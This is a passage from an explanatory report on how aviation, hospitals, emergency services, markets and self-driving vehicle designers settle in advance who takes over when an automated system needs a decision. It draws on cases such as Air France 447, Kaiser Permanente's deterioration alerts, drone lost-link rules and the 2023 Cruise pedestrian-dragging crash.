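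Escalation did not help either. The second copilot concentrated on calling the captain, who returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. He had the most authority, but he had missed everything that would have explained the situation, and his colleagues could only tell him that they had lost control and did not understand why.

### When are warnings, training and monitoring enough?

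Manufacturers can reasonably reply that drivers would not be left unprepared. A car can sound an alert, drivers can practise taking over, and a camera can check that they are watching. Each measure helps but has limits.

Of the three, warnings have the strongest experimental support, if drivers can hear or feel them. But in the Air France cockpit, a persistent alarm made it harder to notice a more important one. Zhang and colleagues expect little further gain from new kinds of alert. They prefer better preparation, and sensors or links between vehicles that give drivers more time.

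Practice also seems to help. Drivers took over about a second faster the second time, but their first takeover had been shortly before, usually in the same experiment. The Air France copilots had practised recovering from a stall at low altitude, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. The BEA thought such exercises prepared pilots poorly for a surprise at high altitude. Training for drivers should probably include failures they don't expect, though these studies don't show how long the benefit would last.

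Attention monitoring would have mattered most in Tempe, where the Uber operator was looking at her phone. It can prompt a driver to look up before anything goes wrong, or stop the car if nobody responds. Such monitoring does not measure whether the person understands what is happening, and both Air France copilots would presumably have passed a test based on blinking and use of the controls.

How reliable these measures are depends on the time available. In less than about three seconds, the average driver will barely have touched the controls, so the car has to brake or steer by itself. With three to ten seconds, a driver who was already watching the road may well prevent a crash, but the evidence doesn't support relying on someone who was reading. With more than ten seconds, most drivers can probably take over adequately if the situation is simple and they know it is urgent. A human fallback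 looks reasonable when the driver gets a minute's notice of a motorway exit, and the car can stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond.

A default is necessary even then. Suppose 100,000 cars each make one request a day, and drivers respond well and in time to 999 in every 1,000. That still leaves 100 failures a day. The default can help when a driver does nothing, but may not if the driver takes control and makes things worse, as the Air France copilot did.

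There is no good response when a car loses power at 130 km/h, the software can no longer drive, and the person in the seat has only three seconds to take over. Engineers have to prepare for that case before the journey, for instance by fitting a second power supply that lets the car bring itself to a stop.

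## How do aviation, hospitals and emergency services settle in advance who decides?

Pilots, nurses and fire officers also agree before an emergency who will take over a decision and what will happen if that person doesn't respond. The table sets out five such arrangements. The simplest needs two people and three short sentences, and the largest stops share trading across the United States without anyone having to decide.

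| Arrangement | Trigger | Who or what takes over | Form of acceptance | Deadline | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight controls | One pilot wants to hand over or take over | The other pilot | Saying "I have the controls" | None | The pilot who is flying keeps flying |
| Drone that loses its control link | The signal between pilot and drone fails | A route stored in the drone, while controllers keep other aircraft clear | None needed | Depends on the flight plan | The drone follows the route and, if the link stays down, ends its flight |
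| NEWS2 patient score | The score newly reaches 5 or 7 | A clinician trained in acute illness; at 7, a team with critical care skills | Assessing the patient and recording the time | 60 minutes at 5 or 6, 30 minutes at 7 or more | Each hospital sets its own rule |
| Incident command | A better-qualified person takes over, a shift ends or the law requires a change | The new commander | A briefing, then a clear statement that someone records | None | The current commander stays in command |
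| Market-wide trading halt | A share index falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent in a day | A fixed rule | None needed | Immediate | The halt needs no response |

### Taking over a cockpit or a fire

In a training aircraft, the instructor and the student each have a set of controls, so each can assume the other is flying. *Positive exchange of controls*, a tip from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), describes a three-step exchange to prevent this. An instructor who wants to fly says "I have the controls", the student answers "You have the controls", and the instructor repeats "I have the controls". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, strongly recommends this kind of exchange and wants the instructor and student to review it before take-off.

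The third sentence confirms that the instructor heard the reply. An instructor who offers the controls and hears nothing back keeps flying, which is a sound default. The exchange would have been useful on Air France 447, where one copilot took the controls and the other immediately took them back.

The argument for the exchange is based on custom and common sense, not on a measured fall in accidents. The exchange also takes a few seconds, which is fine in a flying lesson but too long for a driver who has three seconds to avoid a crash.

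A fire or a flood involves more people, and command may pass from one person to another several times. US emergency services use the Incident Command System, in which one incident commander, or sometimes a joint group, runs the response. According to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), whichever agency has primary legal authority over the incident chooses the person at the scene who first establishes command. Command can then move when someone better qualified takes over, when the incident changes and the law requires a transfer, or when a shift ends.

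The incoming commander should first assess the scene with the current one, then get a briefing, face to face if possible. FEMA's *Transfer of Command Briefing Elements* lists what the briefing should cover, including the state of the incident, the objectives, who is doing what, which resources are on the way and how the incident is likely to develop. FEMA's *Transfer of Command (Continued)* tells commanders to state clearly when command has passed and to record it.

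Under the Incident Command System, a senior officer who arrives and starts giving orders has not yet taken command. The system also ensures that someone always holds residual authority, including over hazards that no plan mentions, which is probably its main strength.

Fire Engineering's *Transfer of Command* recommends ideal steps but acknowledges that crews often cannot follow some or all of them, because of the incident and many other factors. As with the cockpit exchange, support for the procedure comes from long use. A controlled comparison would be hard to arrange because fire chiefs are unlikely to leave command unclear at some fires for the sake of a study.

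### When a drone loses its pilot

A drone pilot on the ground cannot hand over the controls if the radio link has failed, so the operator has to choose the drone's response before the flight. Air traffic controllers also have to know what the drone will do. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) sets out the procedure for controllers.

1. Before the flight, the operator programs a route for the drone to follow if the link fails. It should include altitudes, places to circle and points where the drone can end its flight if the operator cannot recover it. Controllers responsible for the drone must have these details at their workstations in the simplest form.
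2. The link fails. This can mean that commands no longer reach the drone or that its status reports no longer reach the pilot. The drone starts its stored route, and many models automatically transmit the code 7400, which appears on controllers' screens.
3. The controller looks up the procedure for that flight and coordinates with others so that the drone can carry it out. The controller also tells a manager when there is time.
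4. If the drone strays from its route, the controller treats it as an emergency.
5. If nobody can restore the link, the drone must end its flight deliberately.

The FAA moved these instructions into its standing order for controllers in 2017. The UK has since adopted the same code, according to Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400*, although the International Civil Aviation Organization has not yet officially recognised it.

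The drone acts first and people adapt to it, whereas the delivery robot stopped and waited. Controllers need time to adapt, so after a simulation, FAA researchers suggested telling them about a lost link within two minutes and giving them at least four more before the drone turns. At 100 knots, a drone would cover ten nautical miles in those six minutes, so the operator needs to plan for a long straight stretch at the start. The advice is based on what controllers in the simulation preferred, not on a count of collisions.

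The FAA's *14 CFR Part 91, UAS Operations* recommends that agreements between drone operators and controllers also cover a "flyaway", in which a drone follows neither its pilot nor its programmed route. Controllers can then usually do no more than move other aircraft out of the way.

### One patient's score

UK hospitals have staff on hand, but a nurse at three in the morning may hesitate to wake a senior doctor over a patient who looks slightly worse. The National Early Warning Score, now in its second version (NEWS2), removes much of that choice. The nurse scores six measurements using bands from the Royal College of Physicians (2017) and adds two points if the patient is on extra oxygen. An invented patient might score as follows.

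| Measurement | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen in the blood | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | None | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 mmHg | 1 |
| Pulse | 104 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4°C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **6** |

Although none of these readings is very alarming alone, together they require the nurse to tell the patient's medical team immediately and request an urgent assessment by someone trained to treat acutely ill patients. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020) calls for that assessment within 60 minutes.

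If the patient's pulse rises from 104 to 112, it scores 2 points instead of 1, which brings the total to 7 and shortens the deadline to 30 minutes. At that score, the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) requires the nurse to inform a doctor of at least specialist registrar grade, and the responding team must include someone with advanced airway skills. If the patient doesn't improve, a senior clinician should review the case within an hour.

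The college also has rules for missing information. If a nurse uses the right equipment and still cannot get a reading, that alone should trigger an immediate response. If nobody knows whether a patient's confusion is new, staff must assume it is new. That adds 3 points and calls for an urgent assessment, whatever the other readings are. A delivery company could copy this fairly easily by treating a failed depth reading as deep water.

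The rule for when no one responds is weaker. The college tells hospitals to guarantee a response day and night and to have an escalation process that ensures one always comes, but each hospital has to design that process. The provision for a senior review after an hour applies to patients who have not improved, and it doesn't specify whom the nurse should call if the first doctor never appears. A hospital that adopted the thresholds without adding a rule for that case would leave a decision vacuum.

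Under NEWS2, doctors can set a different threshold for a patient whose readings are always unusual, and any concern about a patient should prompt an urgent review whatever the score. The system's operating boundary is the hospital, because the college wants more research before it sets thresholds for patients elsewhere. The prescribed responses rest on expert opinion. The score can identify patients at higher risk, but that doesn't show that 30 minutes is the right deadline or that a registrar is the right person to call.

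### A rule that stops the market

US stock exchanges halt trading by a fixed rule when the market falls sharply, so no individual has to decide. Trading stops on every exchange when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. The NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives three thresholds. If the index had closed at 6,000 the day before, trading would stop for at least 15 minutes at 5,580 (down 7 per cent) and again at 5,220 (down 13 per cent), and for the rest of the day at 4,800 (down 20 per cent). Each of the first two halts can happen only once a day, and neither can happen after 3:25 p.m.

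Nobody has to judge whether the fall makes sense or find a person with the authority to stop trading. Restarting trading takes more work. On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), firms called designated market makers sometimes have to set a share's reopening price by hand, which can take longer than the 15 minutes.

Exchanges have had to revise the thresholds for halting trading several times. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), the order that made the present rules permanent, gives the history. After the 1987 crash, exchanges set the thresholds in points of the Dow Jones index. In October 1997 a fall of 350 points triggered the first halt, although by then that was a drop of only 4.5 per cent. Trading resumed after half an hour and the market fell to the next threshold. The exchanges switched to percentages, with the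 first threshold at 10 per cent. In May 2010 the market dropped 9 per cent and rebounded without a halt, and in 2012 the exchanges lowered the first threshold to 7 per cent.

The new thresholds triggered trading halts on four days in March 2020. Trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped promptly each time. About 5,000 options trades went through after the halts began, and the exchanges cancelled them. The NYSE concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC found the evidence on that point inconclusive, though it saw no sign of harm. The rule therefore stops trading as designed, but whether it reduces losses is still uncertain.

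It also covers only one kind of trouble. A halt for the whole market would not have saved Knight Capital.

### Kaiser Permanente's deterioration alerts

The best evidence that an arrangement like these can reduce harm when an AI system issues the alert comes from Kaiser Permanente, a health system that runs 21 hospitals in Northern California. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) evaluated its program, called Advance Alert Monitor. The program's predictive model is a logistic regression, a formula that turns weighted measurements into a probability. It is simple by current standards, and Kaiser's researchers fitted it to records of 649,418 hospital stays.

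An alert passes through several people.

1. Every hour the software estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. It uses laboratory results, vital signs, existing illnesses and other information from the patient's record.
2. If the risk reaches 8 per cent, an alert goes to specially trained nurses who work remotely. Staff on the ward do not see it.
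3. A remote nurse reviews the record and contacts the rapid-response nurse at the patient's hospital.
4. The rapid-response nurse assesses the patient and contacts the patient's physician.
5. The physician decides what to do, which may mean a move to intensive care, an urgent palliative care consultation or both.
6. The remote nurse keeps following the case and checks that the hospital team meets the program's standards.

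Kaiser gave the rapid-response nurses no regular patients and kept them on duty around the clock. They had the authority to start the assessment and, just as importantly, the time to do it. Under Step 6, someone outside the ward is still watching if the hospital team does nothing. The warning comes up to 12 hours ahead, so there is no need to rush.

Kaiser uses remote nurses largely because most alerts do not precede a crisis. A patient with an 8 per cent risk has a 92 per cent chance of not having a crisis in the next 12 hours. At the chosen threshold, the model produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. In the two pilot hospitals, Kaiser had shown the scores to clinicians on a dashboard. It then moved the screening to remote nurses so that ward staff would not tire of alerts and start ignoring them.

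It also misses about half of the patients who deteriorate. The six steps never start for those patients, who depend on a nurse or doctor noticing the problem.

#### Did fewer patients die?

Kaiser switched the program on at its other 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues could therefore compare patients who triggered an alert with patients who would have triggered one if their hospital had already had the system. They found the second group by applying the model to old records.

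| | Alerts led to a response | No alerts yet |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays that reached the threshold | 15,487 | 28,462 |
| Died within 30 days | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Admitted to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |
| Average stay among survivors | 6.5 days | 7.2 days |

After adjustment for age, severity of illness, long-term trends and other differences, the risk of death within 30 days was 16 per cent lower with the program (relative risk 0.84, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Escobar and colleagues estimate an absolute reduction of 3.8 percentage points among patients who reached the threshold. Only about 8 per cent of ward patients did, so this comes to three deaths avoided per 1,000 ward patients.

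The extra attention did not appear to come at the expense of other patients on the ward. Among patients who never reached the threshold, the risk of death was about the same with and without the program (relative risk 0.97, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02).

These are good results, but Kaiser did not randomly assign patients to the program or randomize the order in which most hospitals got it. It started with the three hospitals with the most expected deaths and other bad outcomes, in random order, then scheduled the other 16 based on geography and the availability of its installation teams. The comparison group also included every eligible patient from the year before the first hospital started the program. Care may have improved for other reasons in the meantime, and adjusting statistically for trends can remove only part of that problem.

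Escobar and colleagues could not find what the staff had done differently. Vital-sign checks, treatments and changes to patients' care instructions were much the same in both groups. The researchers could not establish exactly when clinicians acted after an alert or what they did, and they accept that a broader change in the hospitals' culture might explain the improvement.

The analysis also counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors. Follow-up seems to have ended with the study, and by its last month all 19 hospitals had the program, so most of these patients would have been in the alert group. About 1,000 stays a month reached the threshold, so even if the researchers had missed every death among the last month's patients, this would explain only about one point of the 4.6-point gap in the table.

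The death rate after an alert was lower at all 19 hospitals once they had the program, although the last three contributed only about 90 stays each. The program probably saved lives, but it is much less clear how much of the benefit came from the model, the remote nurses or the rapid-response teams.

### What have later trials added?

A randomised trial published in 2025 gives stronger evidence that an AI warning can reduce deaths. It tested CONCERN, a system that calculates a patient's risk from what nurses record, on the theory that nurses watch a patient more closely when something worries them. NEJM Journal Watch reports that researchers randomised 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the system or not. In-hospital mortality was 0.55 per cent in units that used it and 0.95 per cent in those that didn't, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

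CONCERN does not depend on a single designated recipient. One of its developers says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that it makes nurses' instincts visible to the whole care team. This complicates the case for Kaiser's arrangement, because the best-designed trial tested a warning that many people could see.

Designating a team has not always helped, either. In an earlier and much smaller randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, alerts went to a rapid-response team. Escobar and colleagues note that patients went home sooner but were no less likely to die or to need intensive care. They also describe a hospital that automated the original NEWS score, which nurses largely ignored, and saw no improvement in either outcome.

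The evidence from 2026 is closer to Kaiser's. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) describes a study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals. The software recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes and automatically notified the hospital's rapid-response team when the risk reached the highest level. After the hospitals introduced the system, mortality fell from 23.1 to 18.6 per cent, and the adjusted odds of death were 18 per cent lower.

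The teams' records provide evidence that the Kaiser study lacked. Hospitals called out a rapid-response team in 25.3 per cent of high-risk stays before the change and 37.5 per cent after it, so the alerts seem to have changed what people did. But no team went out in more than 60 per cent of the later stays, even though the patient had reached the highest risk level. The researchers also credit staff training and greater awareness, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from those of the alerts.

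In another non-randomised trial, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, clinicians could choose whether to respond to an alert. They reassessed or treated 1,409 of 2,906 patients within 24 hours of one. About 1.1 per cent of the patients they reassessed or treated had a cardiac arrest on the ward (roughly 15 arrests), compared with 2.1 per cent of the others (roughly 31).

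This comparison is weak because the clinicians' own behaviour determined who was in each group. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had come, would count as having received no response. Some of the difference could therefore appear even if a doctor's visit did no good. The more useful figure may be that, when clinicians were free not to respond, they left half of the alerts unanswered for a day.

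*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), published in October, sets out the plan for a stronger test in South Korea. In this stepped-wedge trial, groups of patients get the system at different times, as at Kaiser, but in random order. The trial has no results yet.

Most of these studies compare an alert with no alert. None compares two sets of wards that get the same alert, with a named person responsible for responding in only one set. That experiment would show how much of the benefit comes from settling in advance who must act. A hospital group that already has the software could run it fairly cheaply.

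### What doesn't carry over to AI systems?

Hospitals, cockpits and fire scenes already have trained people on duty. When a pilot says "I have the controls", the other pilot can rely on it because the speaker is sitting in front of the instruments and knows how to fly. A software agent, or a tired worker with 200 requests on the screen, can accept a handover without understanding it. Companies that copy this handover would need to record the reply and also check that the recipient has the capacity to decide.

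Such people are expensive to keep available. Kaiser could spread the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals, but Escobar and colleagues doubt that many other hospitals could do the same. A firm with a few dozen delivery robots is in a worse position, though it could perhaps share a night desk with other firms if the desk's staff had authority to move each firm's robots and knew enough about them.

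Hospital hazards are also better known. Kaiser's model was trained on 19,153 stays in which patients had deteriorated, and NEWS2 uses the same measurements for everyone. An AI system outside its operating boundary may encounter something that nobody has thought to measure. Hospitals partly cover that case by telling nurses to call for help whenever a patient worries them, whatever the score. That rule depends on a nurse being at the bedside, and nobody was with the robot on the traffic island.

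Even a simple rule may depend on people in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose the delivery company borrowed the stored route from drones, so that a robot that got no reply would go back the way it came. A drone can follow its stored route fairly safely because a controller keeps other aircraft away. Nobody clears the road for the robot, and on the night of the flood its route back was under water.

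The time available differs just as much. Kaiser's staff had up to 12 hours and a NEWS2 team has at least half an hour, while a driver may have ten seconds. The hospital model fits AI systems whose problems develop over hours, such as a laboratory model that starts producing odd results. It could also work for a software agent whose task can safely wait until a person has read the request.

Finally, these fields rarely handle many cases at once. During the study, about 34 stays a day reached the alert threshold across Kaiser's 19 hospitals, fewer than two per hospital. Kaiser's remote nurses would also fall behind in a surge like the one Waymo's assistants faced during the San Francisco blackout.

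Drones may soon test how well procedures set in advance work in heavy traffic. Lost-link procedures can differ between drones, so a controller has to look up the right one. This is manageable while few drones share the airspace. The United States is preparing rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, and Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on 3 December that the final version was still under federal review. If such flights become common and a network failure disconnects a hundred drones at once, controllers will have to look up the procedure for each one. A standard route for every drone in an area would be quicker to apply, but it might send them all to the same place.

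## When is stopping a safe default?

A fixed-wing drone that loses its radio link follows a stored route partly because it can't stop in mid-air. A car can stop almost anywhere, so stopping is the usual default when nobody can decide in time. Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car is and what has just happened to it.

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can respond to a fault by stopping its normal job and moving to a condition with acceptable risk. A train's air brakes are fail-safe because the drop in pressure from a burst hose applies them. A fail-operational system has to keep doing its job despite the fault. An airliner's flight controls must be fail-operational, so manufacturers fit several computers, and if one fails, the others keep control. Brettin and colleagues also use an intermediate category, fail-degraded, for a system that stays safe but works less well than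 usual. An airliner flying on one of its two engines would qualify.

Even a fail-safe machine needs some parts to keep working until it reaches a safe condition. Under UN Regulation 157, a car at 130 km/h may take 19 seconds to warn its driver and stop, and its brakes, steering and sensors have to work for that long.

Stopping can also be the wrong response for a machine that is able to stop. A train on fire in a tunnel may be safer driving out before it stops. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that robots have no universally safe stop, since halting can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with something. A two-legged robot that cuts the power to its motors falls over. A robot that freezes while helping a patient out of bed leaves the patient half standing, so its default should probably be to lower the patient before stopping.

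### What counts as a minimal risk condition?

People disagree about how good a road vehicle's stop has to be. Under SAE J3016, a minimal risk condition only has to be a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the remaining risk does not have to be minimal, despite the name.

The term "minimal risk condition" matters because it separates two of the standard's levels of automation. At level 3, the car drives itself but a person has to take over when alerted. At level 4, the driving system has to reach a minimal risk condition without anyone's help. If any stop counts as a minimal risk condition, a car that halts in the middle of a motorway lane has met the requirement.

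Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who commented on Waymo's traffic jams, thinks the definition needs a minimum standard. In a 2022 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, he proposed splitting the term in two. The "attainable" condition is the best state the car can reach given everything that has gone wrong, including in its driving system. The "expected" condition is the state it should reach given its surroundings and the rest of the vehicle, regardless of the driving system's limits. To meet the expected condition, the car must stop outside any active traffic lane unless the rest of the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it. Smith's three examples all involve a level 4 system.

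| What happens | Attainable condition | Expected condition | Has the driving system failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stopped in the lane | Stopped in the lane | No |
| A blizzard or a crash blocks a narrow road | Stopped in the lane | Stopped in the lane | No |
| The car hits a deer, loses sensors and cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear | Stopped in the lane | Stopped on the shoulder | Yes |

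After hitting the deer, the car should still stop in its lane if it can do nothing better. Smith only wants that stop to count as a failure.

His main argument is that the definition of level 4 is otherwise circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a given system can reach, every system that manages to stop has reached it. This would eliminate level 3, because the standard example of level 3 is a car that stops when its driver doesn't respond but cannot reliably get to the shoulder. Poor design would also lower the standard, since a car with no backup power supply would pass by stopping wherever the power failed.

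After the San Francisco blackout, Smith applied the argument to robotaxis. If a car waiting for remote assistance only pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, it is arguably level 3. That label is awkward because level 3 relies on a person who can take over, and a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel.

There are reasonable arguments for leaving the term flexible. Under J3016, how a car reaches the condition depends on the failure, the operating boundary and the circumstances at the time. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, also makes the form of the condition depend heavily on the operating boundary. A shuttle that moves at walking pace around a private campus may have no shoulder to reach and little traffic to avoid. On a city street with parked cars along both kerbs, Smith's exception for the surroundings would presumably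 apply, but someone would have to decide how far the car must search for a gap.

Smith concedes that it can also be hard to say where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. When a failed brake actuator forces a car to stop in its lane, the stop is acceptable if the actuator belongs to the vehicle but a failure if it belongs to the driving system. In a robotaxi designed from scratch, there may be no clear boundary between the two.

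A floor could also encourage designers to keep a car moving when it should stay where it is, which is the mistake a Cruise robotaxi made in 2023. On balance, Smith's floor seems worth having as a test of whether a system did what its maker promised, but it would be a poor instruction to the car, which can only do what is attainable.

The standard has not settled the matter. The current edition of J3016 is still SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A revision of the matching international text began in August 2023, according to the German project listing *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (DIN), but no new edition seems to have come out. Smith expects the term to become "mitigated risk condition" and regrets the change.

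SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April comment on the UN's draft rules for automated driving, already uses the new term. It notes that a company would not have to report a car that reached the condition in an unsafe place. The draft also did not define an unsafe place. "Mitigated" is more accurate because it means only that the risk is lower than it was, but it makes a minimum level of safety no easier to identify.

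### How early must the backup take over?

Even when a car has a safe place to stop, it must start braking early enough to stop there. Run-time assurance is a way of building a machine so that its backup always starts in time. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s.

A main controller does the normal work. It may be a neural network that is too complicated to verify. A backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking in a straight line, so engineers can check it thoroughly. A monitor selects which controller is in command.

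The monitor only has to check whether the backup could still reach a safe state if it took over a moment from now, and switch to the backup just before that stops being possible. It doesn't have to work out whether the main controller is making a mistake, which would be nearly as hard as driving.

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The backup needs 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s².

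distance while reacting = 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres

braking distance = 15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres

total = 30 metres

The switch must therefore come before the gap shrinks to 30 metres. If the monitor checks the gap every tenth of a second, the vehicle travels 1.5 metres between checks, so the threshold should be at least 31.5 metres.

Uber's software in Tempe did almost the reverse, holding back the brakes for a second after it had recognised the emergency.

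The guarantee holds only if the numbers behind it are correct. On a wet road where the brakes manage 2.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 52.5 metres to stop. If the monitor still switches at 30 metres, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 10.6 metres a second, or 38 km/h, even though every part works as its engineers verified. The engineers could set the threshold at 52.5 metres in all weathers, but then the vehicle would brake unnecessarily on dry days, and passengers and following drivers would suffer.

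The monitor also has to see far enough ahead for the vehicle to stop in time. In fog that limits its view to 25 metres, a vehicle on a dry road should go no faster than about 13.5 metres a second, because above that speed it could not stop for something that had just come into view. If the monitor relies on the same cameras as the main controller, an obstacle that the cameras miss will not trigger a switch. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns more generally that redundant parts may share software, calibration or a power supply, and so fail together.

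Engineers also have to choose the safe state carefully. A car that can stop within 30 metres is not safe if those 30 metres end on a railway crossing. The monitor should keep the car off the crossing until there is room on the far side, as human drivers learn to do. If the delivery robot's backup is to return to the pavement, it has to turn back while the water behind it is still shallow.

### Remote driving when the connection fails

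Brettin and colleagues apply much the same idea to places. In May 2026 they proposed that a company should allow remote driving or remote assistance only in places where the vehicle could still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if it lost its connection. A minimal risk manoeuvre is the action that brings a vehicle to a minimal risk condition.

Brettin and colleagues offer the proposal as a response to the case of the car that loses its connection in the middle of roadworks. Companies usually try to prevent this by choosing routes with good network coverage. Brettin and colleagues think no operator can guarantee a connection, since it depends on masts the operator doesn't control and on how many other people are using them. They would rather assume the connection will fail and make sure the car can cope.

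The car's own driving system is a poor backup here, because the car called for help when that system could not handle the roadworks. Braking in a straight line is simpler but may still be too risky. In earlier work, some of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road with another car behind it. They varied how hard the remotely driven car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and judged the risk of a rear-end collision too high even when the car braked no harder than a person would.

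So they suggest a dedicated backup system that only brings the car to an adequate stop. In their example, the driving system can handle a motorway with a limit of 80 km/h in dry weather. A remote driver can also handle it in rain, and the backup can stop the car safely in rain. Neither the driving system nor the remote driver can cope with snow. A regulator could then permit the route in summer and refuse it in winter, when snow might leave the car with no reliable way to stop.

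Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that this takes away much of the appeal of remote driving. A company can no longer use it to get a car through every situation the software can't handle, because the backup has to work in those situations too. The researchers also accept that a car with such a backup is in effect level 4, so a company that hires remote drivers to avoid building a level 4 car would have to build part of one anyway.

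The backup would be the easier part of self-driving to build, because a system that only has to find a reasonable place to stop among traffic cones does not need to know how to drive through them. British guidance already asks for some self-driving ability on board in case the link fails, and Germany's rules for remotely driven cars require a minimal risk manoeuvre but do not say in detail how it should work. Brettin and colleagues have not built or tested the backup, so it is hard to say how many roads would remain open to remote driving under their rule. They allow for exceptions, such as a passenger in immediate danger or a rescue after a natural disaster, where driving without a backup might be better than not driving.

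Under the rule, the delivery robot would have to stay off wide crossings at any hour unless it could get clear of the road without the help line.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was crossing Market Street in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian had stepped out against the signal and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. Cruise commissioned a law firm to investigate and filed the firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

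| Seconds after impact | What the Cruise car did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph; the software recorded a side impact |
| 0.23 | Ran over her with its left front wheel |
| 1.78 | Stopped |
| 1.83 | Began to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | Registered a loss of traction as her body resisted the movement |
| 5.8 | Detected a mismatch between its wheels and began to stop |
| 8.8 | Came to rest about 20 feet further on, after reaching 7.7 mph |

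Exponent calculated that the car would have stopped in time to avoid the first impact if it had begun to brake when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. It sent the brake command 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent also thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, which is fair, but the car's second movement is much harder to excuse.

Cruise's engineers had chosen the car's response to a collision in advance, according to what it hit and where. A frontal impact with a person called for an emergency stop. A side impact counted as less severe, so the car would pull over to the outermost lane to get out of the traffic. To locate the impact, the software used the positions of nearby objects just beforehand. The pedestrian was so low and close that the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only one raised leg, bent towards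 the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car.

The software's second mistake was to reject the car's position as a place to stop, because its map had the edge of the lane wrong. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, so it had no reason to move even after a side impact. If the software had got either the impact or the lane right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

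The software was wrong about where the pedestrian was, so recognising her as one would not have been enough. After a collision, it already treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person.

Another default ended the dragging. As the car dragged her, one rear wheel turned at a different speed from the others. The software stopped the car because it treated this as a fault in the car, not because it detected a person. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

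This case is hard to call a decision vacuum in the strict sense, because someone had decided what the car should do after a side impact. Pulling over may well be sensible after a scrape with a parked van. The harm came from applying that decision when a woman was under the car. When detection fails, a default can therefore be worse than doing nothing. If the car had stayed where it first stopped, it would not have dragged her.

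The published findings call for some caution, because Cruise paid for the investigation, supplied the data and redacted parts of the technical report. Koopman advises readers to assume the reports show the company in the best possible light. Even so, Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without finding out what had happened. Cruise updated the software and recalled 950 cars that November.

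Koopman recommends that a car wait for remote assistance after a collision before it moves again, but the Cruise car waited only a twentieth of a second. Its remote staff connected within about five seconds, when the car was already pulling over. One of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet. If the car had waited ten seconds or so, someone might have had time to keep it still.

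Cruise had been criticized when its cars blocked traffic, and Koopman suspects that this is why it chose to move so quickly. The San Francisco blackout later showed how much trouble waiting cars can cause. After a collision with a person, however, pulling over gains little, because the lane will probably be blocked anyway once an ambulance arrives, and it risks dragging someone trapped under the car. Suppose that someone ends up under the car in one in 50 of these collisions, and that the software misses this one time in five. A fleet that pulls over whenever the software sees no one underneath would drag one person for every 250 collisions. Waiting would prevent this but block the 250 lanes for somewhat longer.

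On a fast road at night, moving might be safer than staying put, because traffic could hit the stationary car and anyone near it. A fixed rule could account for this by depending on the type of road, with the car staying put if nobody answers on a city street. Smith's floor would not have required the Cruise car to move, since a person under the wheels surely counts as the surroundings preventing it, but the software would have had to detect her to apply that exception.

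The emergency crews who arrived about eight minutes after the crash knew she was trapped under the car, and they used its link to ask the remote staff to keep it still while they freed her. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). The car had stopped with a rear wheel on her legs, so even moving it to release her would have needed someone who could see exactly where she was.

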